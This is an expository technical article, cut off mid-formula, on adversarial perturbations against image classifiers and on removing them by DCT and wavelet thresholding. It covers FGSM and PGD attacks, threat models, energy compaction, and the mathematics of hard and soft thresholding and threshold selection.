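# Removing small adversarial perturbations from images by transform-domain thresholding

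## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of cleaning the input

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes such as "ship" or "truck". To a person, the changed image usually looks the same as the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and compared it with the effect of random noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 16 grey levels out of 255 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise roughly sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly.

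Some defences change how the network learns, while others leave the network alone and try to clean each image before classifying it. Transform-domain thresholding is of the second kind. It rewrites the image as a sum of fixed patterns, deletes the patterns that contribute little, and rebuilds the image from the rest. The hope is that this removes the perturbation but preserves the depicted object.

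### From pixels to scores, and from the gradient to an attack

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The network passes them through a series of layers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The last layer yields one score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits zᵢ into positive numbers that add up to one,

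pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest pᵢ. If the logit for "ship" is 5, the logit for "truck" is 3 and the others lie far below, softmax gives the ship about 88%. An attacker has to close a gap of two.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for all the weights, x for the image and y for the correct class. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so the loss is small when p is high. To adjust the weights, the training program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. The same computation works for the pixels, with the weights held fixed. The result, ∇ₓJ, has one entry for each colour value in the image. The sign of each entry shows which way to change that value slightly to raise the loss, up if the entry is positive and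 down if it is negative.

The simplest way to see why tiny perturbations suffice is to consider a classifier that only multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products, g(x) = wᵀx. A perturbation e changes the score by wᵀe. If no entry of e may exceed ε in size, the greatest change comes from e = ε · sgn(w), which moves every number by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then moves by ε‖w‖₁, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) starts from this result. If each of 3,072 weights has magnitude 0.01 and ε is 8 grey levels, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by 0.96. Changes of the same 8 levels with random signs would typically move it by 0.017, about 55 times less, because most of them cancel.

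Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this linear account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing against the then common view that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was to blame. In their account, the damage grows with the number of pixels even when the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that a small perturbation turns few of its ReLUs on or off. Near a given image, the network therefore acts much like a linear classifier whose weights are given by the gradient.

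### Budgets and attacks

Write the attacked image as x + e, with x the clean image and e the perturbation. Researchers measure the size of e in three ways:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget ε is a limit on this norm, ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, however much each of them changes.

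These norms can give different rankings of the same perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8 and an ℓ2 norm of about 443, while changing one colour value by 200 gives 200 in both. The single-value change is therefore smaller in ℓ2 but 25 times as large in ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly. The usual perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 3% of the pixel range (papers that scale pixels to between 0 and 1 write it as 8/255 or 0.031).

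The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, carries the linear recipe over to a network. It computes the gradient once and spends the whole budget on every value:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" shows a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large network at the time, classified differently after each pixel was changed by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

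Since a network is only roughly linear, the best direction shifts as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π clips every value to within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start the attack from a random point within that range. Much the same procedure is called iterated FGSM when it starts from the clean image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

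PGD's extra steps make it a much stronger attack than FGSM. Yuan and He (2020), in *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, tested an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier at a perturbation budget of 8. It correctly classified 94.38% of the clean images, 31.89% after FGSM, and 0.00% after PGD.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of the perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. Its objective is that size plus a constant c times a penalty, which stays positive until a wrong class has the highest logit. The attack searches for the smallest c that still produces an error, so the perturbation it finds is close to the smallest that works, usually in the ℓ2 norm. To compare C&W with other attacks at equal strength, *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) scales its perturbations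 up and reports the normalised ℓ2 distance, ‖e‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ averaged over the images.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a classifier labels correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked images that it labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is specific to one attack at one perturbation budget, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against attack scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, all at ε = 8. As Carlini and Wagner point out, attacks can only put an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack may always be found.

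### What the attacker knows

The figures also depend on how much the attacker knows. Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) distinguish three levels in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*. A black-box attacker knows neither the classifier's gradients nor the defence, and typically computes the perturbation on a substitute network, relying on it to fool the target too. This often works; Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many of their perturbations fooled separately trained networks, even ones trained on different images. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier but doesn't know that the image is cleaned first. A white-box attacker knows the classifier and the defence.

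Papers use these terms differently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call the grey-box case "semi-white box". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "gray-box" for a range of partial knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks, where a black-box attacker may send images to the classifier and observe the answers.

The gap between the levels can be large. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 50.0% of images when 7-step PGD used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when the perturbations were computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they were computed on a copy that had undergone only ordinary training. A defence tested only on perturbations computed on other networks can therefore look much stronger than it is. NIST notes that defences in this field have a history of doing well against weak attackers and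 then failing against stronger ones.

The most important test of a defence is an adaptive attack, a white-box attack designed for that particular defence. Thresholding hinders such an attack because the gradient is zero through any coefficient that the defence has set to zero. The standard workaround is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). BPDA runs the defence unchanged but, when computing gradients, replaces any step that lacks useful gradients with a smooth approximation.

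### Cleaning the image or changing the classifier

A defence that cleans the input places a function g in front of the classifier h, so that the system computes h(g(x + e)) in place of h(x + e). Guo and colleagues ask three things of g. It should remove the perturbation, it should keep enough of the image for a correct classification, and it should go on working when the attacker has information about it. In transform-domain thresholding the whole system runs in four steps:

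1. Transform the image into coefficients, each of which gives the amount of one basis function, a fixed pattern, in the image. Often a discrete cosine transform does this separately for every block of 8 × 8 pixels, turning 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients.
2. Set every coefficient between −δ and δ to zero. This interval is the deadzone.
3. Transform the remaining coefficients back into pixels.
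4. Give the resulting image to the classifier.

The transform and its inverse cancel exactly, so any cleaning happens in the thresholding. Any part of the perturbation that falls on a retained coefficient can pass through to the classifier.

Adversarial training takes the opposite route and changes the classifier instead of the image. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a search for weights that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation within the budget:

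min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + e, y) ]

Each training step attacks the current network with PGD, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. This takes a lot of computation, since every step contains a whole attack, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The gain in robustness has lasted, though. Athalye and colleagues broke or weakened seven of the nine defences they examined, but their attacks on adversarial training still left 47% of images correctly classified, in line with the original claims. NIST includes adversarial training, but not input cleaning, among three classes of defence that have proved resilient.

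Adversarial training has improved since. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers, with adversarial accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 ranging from 43.21% to 70.69%. However, *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that hardened models are still substantially less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture.

Thresholding is appealing mostly for practical reasons, since it needs no retraining and can be placed in front of an existing classifier. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues say their front end could complement defences that modify training. But thresholding also lowers accuracy on clean images, because some of the coefficients it deletes belong to the picture.

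How well thresholding works depends on two assumptions, which Yuan and He state when they introduce their version. The first is that image content is concentrated in a few large coefficients, which the deadzone leaves unchanged. The second is that the perturbation is small in every coefficient, so zeroing the many small coefficients removes most of it. If both hold, some threshold δ lies above nearly all of the perturbation and below most of the content.

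Decades of image compression support the assumption about image content, but the assumption about the perturbation seems weaker. Yuan and He treat the perturbation as white noise, which their transform would spread evenly over all coefficients, but an FGSM perturbation follows the signs of a gradient and is not random. The budget ε also limits the change to each pixel, not to each coefficient. Many small pixel changes can therefore align with one basis function and produce a large change in its coefficient, just as they can align with the weights of a linear classifier. Whether attackers' perturbations do this in practice has to be measured, and the following sections test each assumption separately.

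## How the blockwise cosine transform concentrates image content

Whether a few large coefficients hold most of an image, as thresholding assumes, depends on the transform as well as the picture. The usual transform for this defence is the blockwise discrete cosine transform (DCT), the one inside JPEG. CCITT (1992), the standards body that published JPEG, gives this formula for the coefficients of each 8 × 8 block:

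S(u,v) = ¼ · c(u) · c(v) · Σ s(i,j) · cos[(2i+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2j+1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over all 64 pixels, and the symbols have these meanings:

- s(i,j) is the grey level in column i and row j, both counted from 0 to 7.
- u and v, also from 0 to 7, count the half-waves across and down the block. At u = 1 the pattern changes once from left to right, and at u = 7 it changes with nearly every column.
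- c(0) is 1/√2, and c is 1 for every other index.

The product of the two cosines and their constants is the basis function ψ. The program computes each coefficient by multiplying the block by ψ pixel by pixel and adding the products, so the coefficient is large when the block resembles ψ. S(0,0), the DC coefficient, is eight times the block's mean. For a flat block at grey level 100, S(0,0) = 800 and the other 63 coefficients are zero.

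The scaling constants matter for thresholding. *An Experimental Study of Transform Coding Using DCT, Hadamard, and PCA* (Ahlawat, 2026) omits them from the sum, which makes the coefficients between four and eight times as large, so a threshold of 20 has a different effect than it would with the constants included.

### Why the transform removes nothing

The same calculation fits into a matrix equation, S = C s Cᵀ, where s is the 8 × 8 table of pixels. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, give the entries of C, which for eight pixels are

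C(k,j) = √(a(k)/8) · cos[(2j+1)kπ/16], with a(0) = 1 and a(k) = 2 otherwise.

The rows of C have length one and are at right angles to each other, so the transform is orthonormal, meaning CᵀC is the identity matrix. Three properties follow from this.

The transform T is linear, so T(x + e) = Tx + Te. The coefficients of an attacked image are therefore those of the clean image x plus those of the perturbation e. The transform is also invertible, since s = CᵀSC recovers every pixel. It preserves energy, the sum of squared values, because ‖Tx‖² = xᵀTᵀTx = xᵀx. For example, a perturbation that changes all 64 pixels of a block by 8 grey levels has an energy of 4,096 both before and after the transform.

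Because the transform preserves energy, when a coefficient is set to zero, the sum of the squared changes to the block's pixels equals the square of that coefficient. For a coefficient of size 10, the sum is exactly 100 squared grey levels.

### Why similar neighbours produce few large coefficients

*The Discrete Cosine Transform* (Strang, 1999) proves that the rows of C are orthogonal, and the proof also helps explain why the transform concentrates image content. It uses a symmetric matrix that computes second differences, −r(j−1) + 2r(j) − r(j+1), along a row of pixels, with the end pixels repeated beyond the border. The cosine patterns are eigenvectors of this matrix, meaning that the matrix only rescales them, and eigenvectors that a symmetric matrix rescales by different factors are orthogonal.

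From that matrix it follows that, for a row of eight pixels r with coefficients R,

Σ [r(j+1) − r(j)]² = Σ λ(k) R(k)², where λ(k) = 2 − 2cos(kπ/8).

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. The weight λ on the right side rises from 0 for the flat pattern to 0.15 for k = 1 and 3.85 for k = 7. If neighbours differ little, the coefficients with large weights must be small. For example, if each pixel differs from the next by 5 grey levels, the left side is 175 and R(7) can be at most 6.7 in magnitude, while a mean brightness of 100 gives R(0) a value of 283.

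The argument also has a statistical version. If two neighbouring pixels have the same variance and a correlation of ρ = 0.9, their scaled sum, (a + b)/√2, has 1.9 times the variance of one pixel, and their scaled difference, (a − b)/√2, has 0.1 times that variance. This two-point DCT therefore puts 95% of the variance, which the pixels shared equally, into one coefficient. For a row of eight pixels whose correlation is ρ raised to the power of their distance, again with ρ = 0.9, the first coefficient has an expected 77% of the energy and the second 13%. At ρ = 0.5 the first coefficient's share drops to 31%, and for uncorrelated pixels every coefficient has an equal share of one eighth.

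Strang recounts that Ahmed, Natarajan and Rao introduced the DCT in 1974 to approximate the Karhunen–Loève basis, which is the best possible basis for signals that follow this model of correlated pixels. Although the Karhunen–Loève basis depends on ρ, the fixed DCT basis is close to it.

The DCT also handles borders better than the Fourier transform, which represents a row of pixels as if it repeated endlessly. If a row runs from dark to bright, its bright end meets the dark start of the next copy, and reproducing that jump takes many high frequencies. The DCT represents the row as if it were followed by its mirror image, which avoids the jump because the bright end meets an equally bright pixel.

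### A strong edge, worked through

A sharp edge is a harder case than gentle shading. Take a block whose four left columns lie 60 grey levels below its mean and whose four right columns lie 60 above. All eight rows are identical, so every coefficient with v above 0 vanishes. For even u the pattern is the same on the left and the right, and the two halves of the block cancel. Apart from the mean, this leaves only u = 1, 3, 5 and 7, with

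S(u,0) = −60 · √8 · Σ cos[(2i+1)uπ/16], summed over i = 0 to 3.

For u = 1 the cosines add up to 2.563, which gives about −435.

| Coefficient | Value | Square | Share of energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S(1,0) | −435 | 189,225 | 82% |
| S(3,0) | 153 | 23,409 | 10% |
| S(5,0) | −102 | 10,404 | 5% |
| S(7,0) | 87 | 7,569 | 3% |

The squared coefficients add up to 230,607, which differs from the pixel energy of 64 × 3,600 = 230,400 only because the coefficients were rounded. Four coefficients describe the whole pattern, even though all 64 pixels differed from the mean by the same amount.

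The result depends partly on where the edge falls. Moving the edge one pixel to the left makes all seven horizontal coefficients non-zero. The largest in magnitude is about −402 and holds 75% of the energy around the mean, and the smallest is 39.

### Approximate sparsity and its measurement

A list of numbers is k-sparse if all but k of them are zero. With its mean subtracted, the centred edge block is exactly 4-sparse, but real photographs almost never have exact zeros. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, therefore use a looser definition. A list is approximately (k, τ)-sparse if everything outside its k largest entries has a Euclidean length of at most τ times the length of the whole list. (They write ε for τ.)

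Ahlawat measures the same property through energy. With the coefficients sorted by size, the share held by the k largest is

E(k) = (|c₁|² + … + |c_k|²) / (|c₁|² + … + |c_d|²),

where d is the number of coefficients. The two measures are related by τ² = 1 − E(k), and this makes energy figures sound better than they might. Retaining 95% of the energy leaves a remainder with 22% of the original length. In the edge block, 5% of the energy around the mean would be 11,520, nearly three times the 4,096 that an attacker can add at a budget of 8.

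Yaroslavsky (2014), in *Compression, Restoration, Resampling, "Compressive Sensing"*, compares four transforms on a test photograph, each applied to the whole image. To hold 95% of its energy took the following shares of the coefficients:

| Transform | Share of coefficients needed |
|---|---:|
| DCT | 7.4% |
| Haar (a wavelet transform) | 8.1% |
| Fourier | 9.6% |
| Walsh (patterns of +1 and −1) | 14% |

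These figures come from a single image, though Yaroslavsky adds that the DCT is among the transforms with the highest energy compaction for most images.

Retaining the last few per cent of the energy takes many more coefficients. *Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that retaining 99% of the energy usually takes between a quarter and a half of the Fourier coefficients. This figure isn't directly comparable with Yaroslavsky's, because the method keeps coefficients in order of frequency, starting from the lowest, and is applied to arrays inside a network as well as to images.

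According to *DCT based Fusion of Variable Exposure Images for HDRI* (2021), Reininger and Gibson tested several distributions on greyscale images and found that the block coefficients other than the mean best fit a Laplacian, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than a bell curve. If all coefficients followed a single Laplacian, the largest tenth would hold about 60% of the energy, against 44% for a bell curve. In photographs, coefficients also tend to be smaller at higher frequencies, which concentrates the energy further. Ma and colleagues cite a fall in proportion to 1/f², where f is the frequency, and find the same concentration at low frequencies in several common image datasets.

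The largest coefficients are not necessarily the ones a classifier needs. Bafna and colleagues trained networks on images reduced to their largest DCT coefficients and lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST and less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. But both datasets contain simple shapes on plain backgrounds. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that depend on texture, such as classifying tissue slides and fabrics. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy on these tasks by up to 10%, although those frequencies carry most of the energy.

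### Block size, whole images and colour

A larger block works better for large structures but worse for small ones. If the 60-level edge runs down the middle of a 16 × 16 block, its main coefficient doubles to about −866. A single pixel that stands out by 100 grey levels affects all 64 coefficients in an 8 × 8 block and changes each by at most 24. In a 16 × 16 block, it changes each coefficient by at most 12.

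Bafna et al. and Şirin et al. take block size to its extreme by applying one DCT to the whole image. Every basis function then spans the full image, so each coefficient mixes contributions from everything in it. Yaroslavsky found that separate 32 × 32 blocks gave almost the same average compaction on his test image, with 95% of the energy in 7.1% of the coefficients, compared with 7.4% for the whole-image DCT. But small objects and outlines have much more weight in the spectrum of their own block than in the global one, so with blocks they are more likely to survive when only the largest coefficients are kept.

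When a program alters each block's coefficients separately, neighbouring blocks may no longer match at the border, which leaves visible seams. Large blocks suit smooth areas such as sky, while small ones suit detail. The *Committee Draft of JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2019) therefore allows DCT blocks of different sizes within one image. In a CIFAR-10 image, an 8 × 8 block covers a sixteenth of the picture, so neighbouring pixels are likely to be less alike than in a large photograph, which weakens the compaction.

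A colour image has three channels, which triples the number of coefficients per block. Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, transform each channel separately and get 192. The red, green and blue channels are highly correlated, as Birchfield (2026) notes in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, so separate transforms store much the same content three times. For example, a grey edge produces the same four coefficients in each channel. JPEG first converts the colours to one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels, so the grey edge appears only in the brightness channel. But the usual conversion is not orthonormal, so it does not preserve energy exactly, and a given δ no longer means the same thing in every channel.

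### Wavelets and learned dictionaries

A basis function is localised if it is zero, or nearly zero, outside a small region. Fourier basis functions cover the whole image, so they are not localised. Blockwise DCT basis functions fall in between, because each one fills its block but is zero outside it.

Wavelets are localised at many scales at once. A wavelet basis consists of shifted and resized copies of one short function ψ, which Shaham and colleagues write as

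ψₖ,b(t) = 2^(k/2) · ψ(2^(k/2)(t − b)).

Here t is a position in the image, b shifts the function, and k sets its width. Raising k makes the function narrower and taller while its energy stays the same. Wide wavelets represent broad changes in brightness, and narrow ones represent fine detail. Shaham and colleagues point out that localisation often gives sparser representations of signals that are not smooth.

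Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, measure differences in brightness between adjacent areas. On an 8 × 8 block, the single bright pixel that needed all 64 DCT coefficients needs ten Haar coefficients, three of which hold 75% of its energy. Besides the mean, the centred edge needs one Haar coefficient, of size 480, because one Haar wavelet has exactly that shape. If the edge is one pixel further left, both transforms need seven. A basis needs the fewest coefficients for content that matches its patterns, and no fixed basis matches all content.

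The patterns can also come from data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthonormal basis that captures the most variance in a set of example blocks. Ahlawat computed a separate basis from each test image's own blocks and compared it with the DCT. PCA brought no clear gain at 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pixels, began to outperform the DCT at 16 × 16, and did much better at 32 × 32. Ahlawat attributes this to better statistics in larger blocks, but overfitting may explain much of the difference. A 512 × 512 image contains only 256 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, and 256 basis functions are enough to reproduce 256 blocks perfectly, regardless of their content.

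A learned dictionary drops the requirement that the patterns be orthogonal. It is a collection of patterns, called atoms, which an algorithm fits to example images so that a few atoms approximate each block well. There are often more atoms than pixels, say 128 for a block of 64. Many different sets of coefficients then give the same block, and a program has to search for a sparse one, for instance by minimising

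‖x − Da‖₂² + μ‖a‖₁,

where the columns of D are the atoms, a holds the coefficients, and a larger μ favours fewer of them. Such a dictionary can fit its training images more closely than a fixed basis. In exchange, the squares of the coefficients no longer add up to the energy of the pixels, and the size of a coefficient no longer gives the cost of deleting it.

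## Hard and soft thresholding, and how the threshold is set

Once an image has been transformed, the defence applies a fixed rule to each coefficient c. Hard thresholding either deletes the coefficient or leaves it alone:

η(c) = 0 if |c| ≤ δ, and η(c) = c otherwise.

Soft thresholding, or shrinkage, deletes the same coefficients and moves all the others towards zero by δ:

S(c) = sgn(c) · max(|c| − δ, 0).

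Another rule keeps a fixed number K of coefficients, those largest in magnitude, and zeroes the rest. This amounts to hard thresholding with a δ that changes from image to image. *Hard Threshold Least Mean Squares Algorithm* (2016) points out that ties can leave more than K coefficients, but ties are rare. Flat areas are a bigger problem. In a block of plain sky, only the DC coefficient comes from the original image, so with K = 5 the other four retained coefficients come from the perturbation, however small it is.

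JPEG uses rounding. It divides each coefficient by a step q, rounds to the nearest integer and later multiplies by q again:

Q(c) = q · round(c/q).

Rounding coefficients to multiples of a step q also creates a deadzone, because every coefficient smaller than q/2 in magnitude becomes zero. Chang, Yu and Vetterli (2000), in *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression*, note that image coders typically make the zero interval either as wide as the other intervals or twice as wide. A deadzone from −23 to 23 is 46 wide, so the step would typically be 46 or 23.

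Here is what the four rules do to one list of seven coefficients:

| Coefficient | Hard, δ = 23 | Soft, δ = 23 | Three largest | Rounded, q = 46 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 108 | 108 | 85 | 108 | 92 |
| −52 | −52 | −29 | −52 | −46 |
| 31 | 31 | 8 | 31 | 46 |
| 24 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 46 |
| −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of squared changes** | 490 | 2,606 | 1,066 | 1,491 |

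With an orthonormal transform, the bottom row also gives the sum of squared changes to the pixels. Hard thresholding changes the image least because it leaves coefficients outside the deadzone unchanged. Rounding can enlarge a coefficient, as it does with 24. Chang and colleagues found that rounding after thresholding added visible noise, and they recommend rounding only when file size also matters.

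### What the rules do to a perturbation

Let a be a coefficient of the clean image and b the perturbation's contribution to it, so that the defence receives a + b. Four cases with δ = 23 cover what can happen:

| a + b | Hard: clean → attacked | Change | Soft: clean → attacked | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 + 8 | 100 → 108 | 8 | 77 → 85 | 8 |
| 3 + 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 25 − 8 | 25 → 0 | −25 | 2 → 0 | −2 |
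| 20 + 4 | 0 → 24 | 24 | 0 → 1 | 1 |

When a perturbation adds 8 to a coefficient of 100, neither rule reduces the perturbation. When it adds 8 to a coefficient of 3, both rules remove it completely, which is the case the defence was designed for. When it lowers a coefficient from 25 to 17, the coefficient falls into the deadzone, and hard thresholding deletes image content that it would otherwise have kept. When it raises a coefficient from 20 to 24, the coefficient leaves the deadzone and hard thresholding keeps its full value, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 24.

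These cases expose an error in the argument that Yuan and He give for their deadzone. They write

η(a + b) = η(a) + η(b) ≈ η(a),

and drop η(b) because the perturbation is small in every coefficient. Their stated reason for the first step is that the transform is linear. But η is not linear. In the four cases η(a) + η(b) comes to 100, 0, 25 and 0, whereas η(a + b) is 108, 0, 0 and 24. The two agree only for 3 + 8. The correct statement is

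η(a + b) − η(a) =
- 0, if a and a + b both lie in the deadzone;
- b, if both lie outside it;
- −a, if only a + b lies in it;
- a + b, if only a lies in it.

The defence does not remove a small perturbation from the large coefficients, which carry most of the picture, although the additive version implies that it removes the perturbation from every coefficient. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because most coefficients of a photograph are small and the deadzone often removes the perturbation from those. Yuan and He also measured the distance between clean and attacked versions of 860 test images and found that it was much smaller after the deadzone than before. That measurement doesn't depend on the faulty equation.

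Rounding behaves differently on large coefficients. With a step of 46, a perturbation of 8 that moves a coefficient from 100 to 108 disappears, because both values round to 92. But if it moves the coefficient from 112 to 120, the rounded values are 92 and 138, so the change grows to 46. If the clean value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of 46, the probability of such a jump is 8/46, so the average change is still 8.

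### Soft thresholding never moves two images apart

Take two numbers a > b and look at the interval between them. Inside the deadzone S is constant, and outside it S rises at the same rate as its input. The difference S(a) − S(b) is therefore the length of the part of the interval that lies outside the deadzone, which cannot exceed the whole length:

|S(a) − S(b)| ≤ |a − b|.

Now apply this to every coefficient of two images x and y, square, and add up. If T is the orthonormal transform, then

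‖S(Tx) − S(Ty)‖₂² ≤ ‖Tx − Ty‖₂² = ‖x − y‖₂².

The inverse transform also preserves length, so cleaning an image x and its perturbed version y = x + e leaves them no farther apart than their original distance, ‖e‖₂.

Hard thresholding, unlike soft thresholding, can amplify a small change in its input. With a threshold of 23, moving a coefficient from 22.9 to 23.1 changes the output from 0 to 23.1, more than a hundred times the input change. Keeping only the K largest coefficients has the same weakness. If K = 1 and two coefficients change from 50 and 49 to 49 and 50, the rule keeps the first before the change and the second after it, so an input distance of 1.4 becomes an output distance of about 70.

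The damage from keeping K coefficients is limited if the clean image is itself sparse. Suppose x has at most k* non-zero coefficients and the rule H keeps K > k* of the attacked coefficients y. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) restates the bound

‖H(y) − x‖₂² ≤ (1 + 2√k* / √(K − k*)) · ‖y − x‖₂².

For the centred edge block, which has four non-zero coefficients besides its mean, keeping 20 coefficients could at most double the squared distance. *A Tight Bound of Hard Thresholding* (2016) proves a sharper bound that some vectors reach exactly, so hard thresholding can in fact increase the distance.

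The guarantee for soft thresholding covers only ℓ2 length, so an individual pixel can still end up further from its clean value. Suppose a perturbation raises one pixel of a block by 2 and lowers the other 63 by 2. If thresholding removes the perturbation's mean of −1.94 and leaves the rest, the ℓ2 length falls from 16 to about 4, but the change to that one pixel grows from 2 to 3.94. A shorter perturbation also isn't necessarily harmless, because its effect on the classifier depends on its direction as well as its length.

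### The price is a bias

Soft thresholding shrinks every retained coefficient by δ, even when nobody has attacked the image, so K retained coefficients add Kδ² to the squared error. The edge block's coefficients of −435, 153, −102 and 87 become −412, 130, −79 and 64. The squared error is 4 × 23² = 2,116, about half of the 4,096 that an attacker can add to a block at a budget of 8. Hard thresholding at the same δ leaves this block unchanged.

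Shrinking the DC coefficient would also darken each block by 23/8, or about 3 grey levels. Chang and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem with wavelets by thresholding only the detail coefficients and leaving the coarse version of the image unchanged.

Chang and colleagues prefer soft thresholding despite its bias. On four greyscale photographs with added Gaussian noise, three soft-thresholding methods gave clearly lower squared errors than the best possible hard thresholds, which they chose using the noise-free originals. They also observe that the jump in hard thresholding produces abrupt artefacts. In a noisy image, a coefficient just above the threshold is often mostly noise, and soft thresholding keeps very little of it.

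Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, report a much larger gap between hard and soft thresholding. Their defence replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbours, then thresholds wavelet coefficients. Of the unattacked images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, it still labelled 39.5% correctly with hard thresholding, compared with 96.1% with VisuShrink and 98.9% with BayesShrink, both soft-thresholding methods. But at the same threshold δ, soft thresholding removes at least as much from every coefficient as hard thresholding does. The much lower accuracy with hard thresholding therefore probably reflects a larger threshold as well as a different rule.

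### The universal threshold

To choose δ, the classical approach asks how large the noise coefficients are likely to get. The statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed the universal threshold,

δ = σ√(2 ln n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of coefficients. If the noise coefficients are independent and Gaussian, the probability that all n lie within this distance of zero approaches one as n grows. The method called VisuShrink applies soft thresholding with this δ, and Shaham and colleagues used the same formula in their defence.

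A perturbation that changes every pixel by the full budget of 8 has a root mean square of 8, so σ = 8 is a natural value to try. The threshold then depends on what counts as one signal:

| Signal | n | δ for σ = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One 8 × 8 block | 64 | 23 |
| One channel of a CIFAR-10 image | 1,024 | 30 |
| One channel of a 224 × 224 image | 50,176 | 37 |

A block of Gaussian noise has about a 78% chance of falling entirely within ±23. But a 224 × 224 image contains 784 such blocks, and about 200 of their noise coefficients would exceed 23 in magnitude. Raising δ to 37 reduces the expected number to 0.16, but it also removes image coefficients with magnitudes between 23 and 37. Chang and colleagues blame the threshold's growth with n for the overly smooth images that VisuShrink is known to produce.

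The formula also needs σ, which the defender doesn't know. Chang and colleagues estimate it from the finest diagonal wavelet coefficients, which contain little of the picture. They divide the median magnitude of these coefficients by 0.6745, because half of all Gaussian values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero. A median magnitude of 5.4 thus gives σ = 8. The estimate will be too low if a perturbation is mostly in coarser patterns. Prakash and colleagues instead chose σ by searching a small range of values on 300 images, and used 0.04, about 10 grey levels, against every attack.

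### BayesShrink and its separate thresholds

Wavelet coefficients come in bands, each of which holds the coefficients for one scale and one orientation. In photographs the coarse bands usually have much larger coefficients than the fine ones, so a single δ is too high for some bands or too low for others. BayesShrink, the method of Chang and colleagues, therefore computes a threshold for each band:

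δ = σ² / σₓ,

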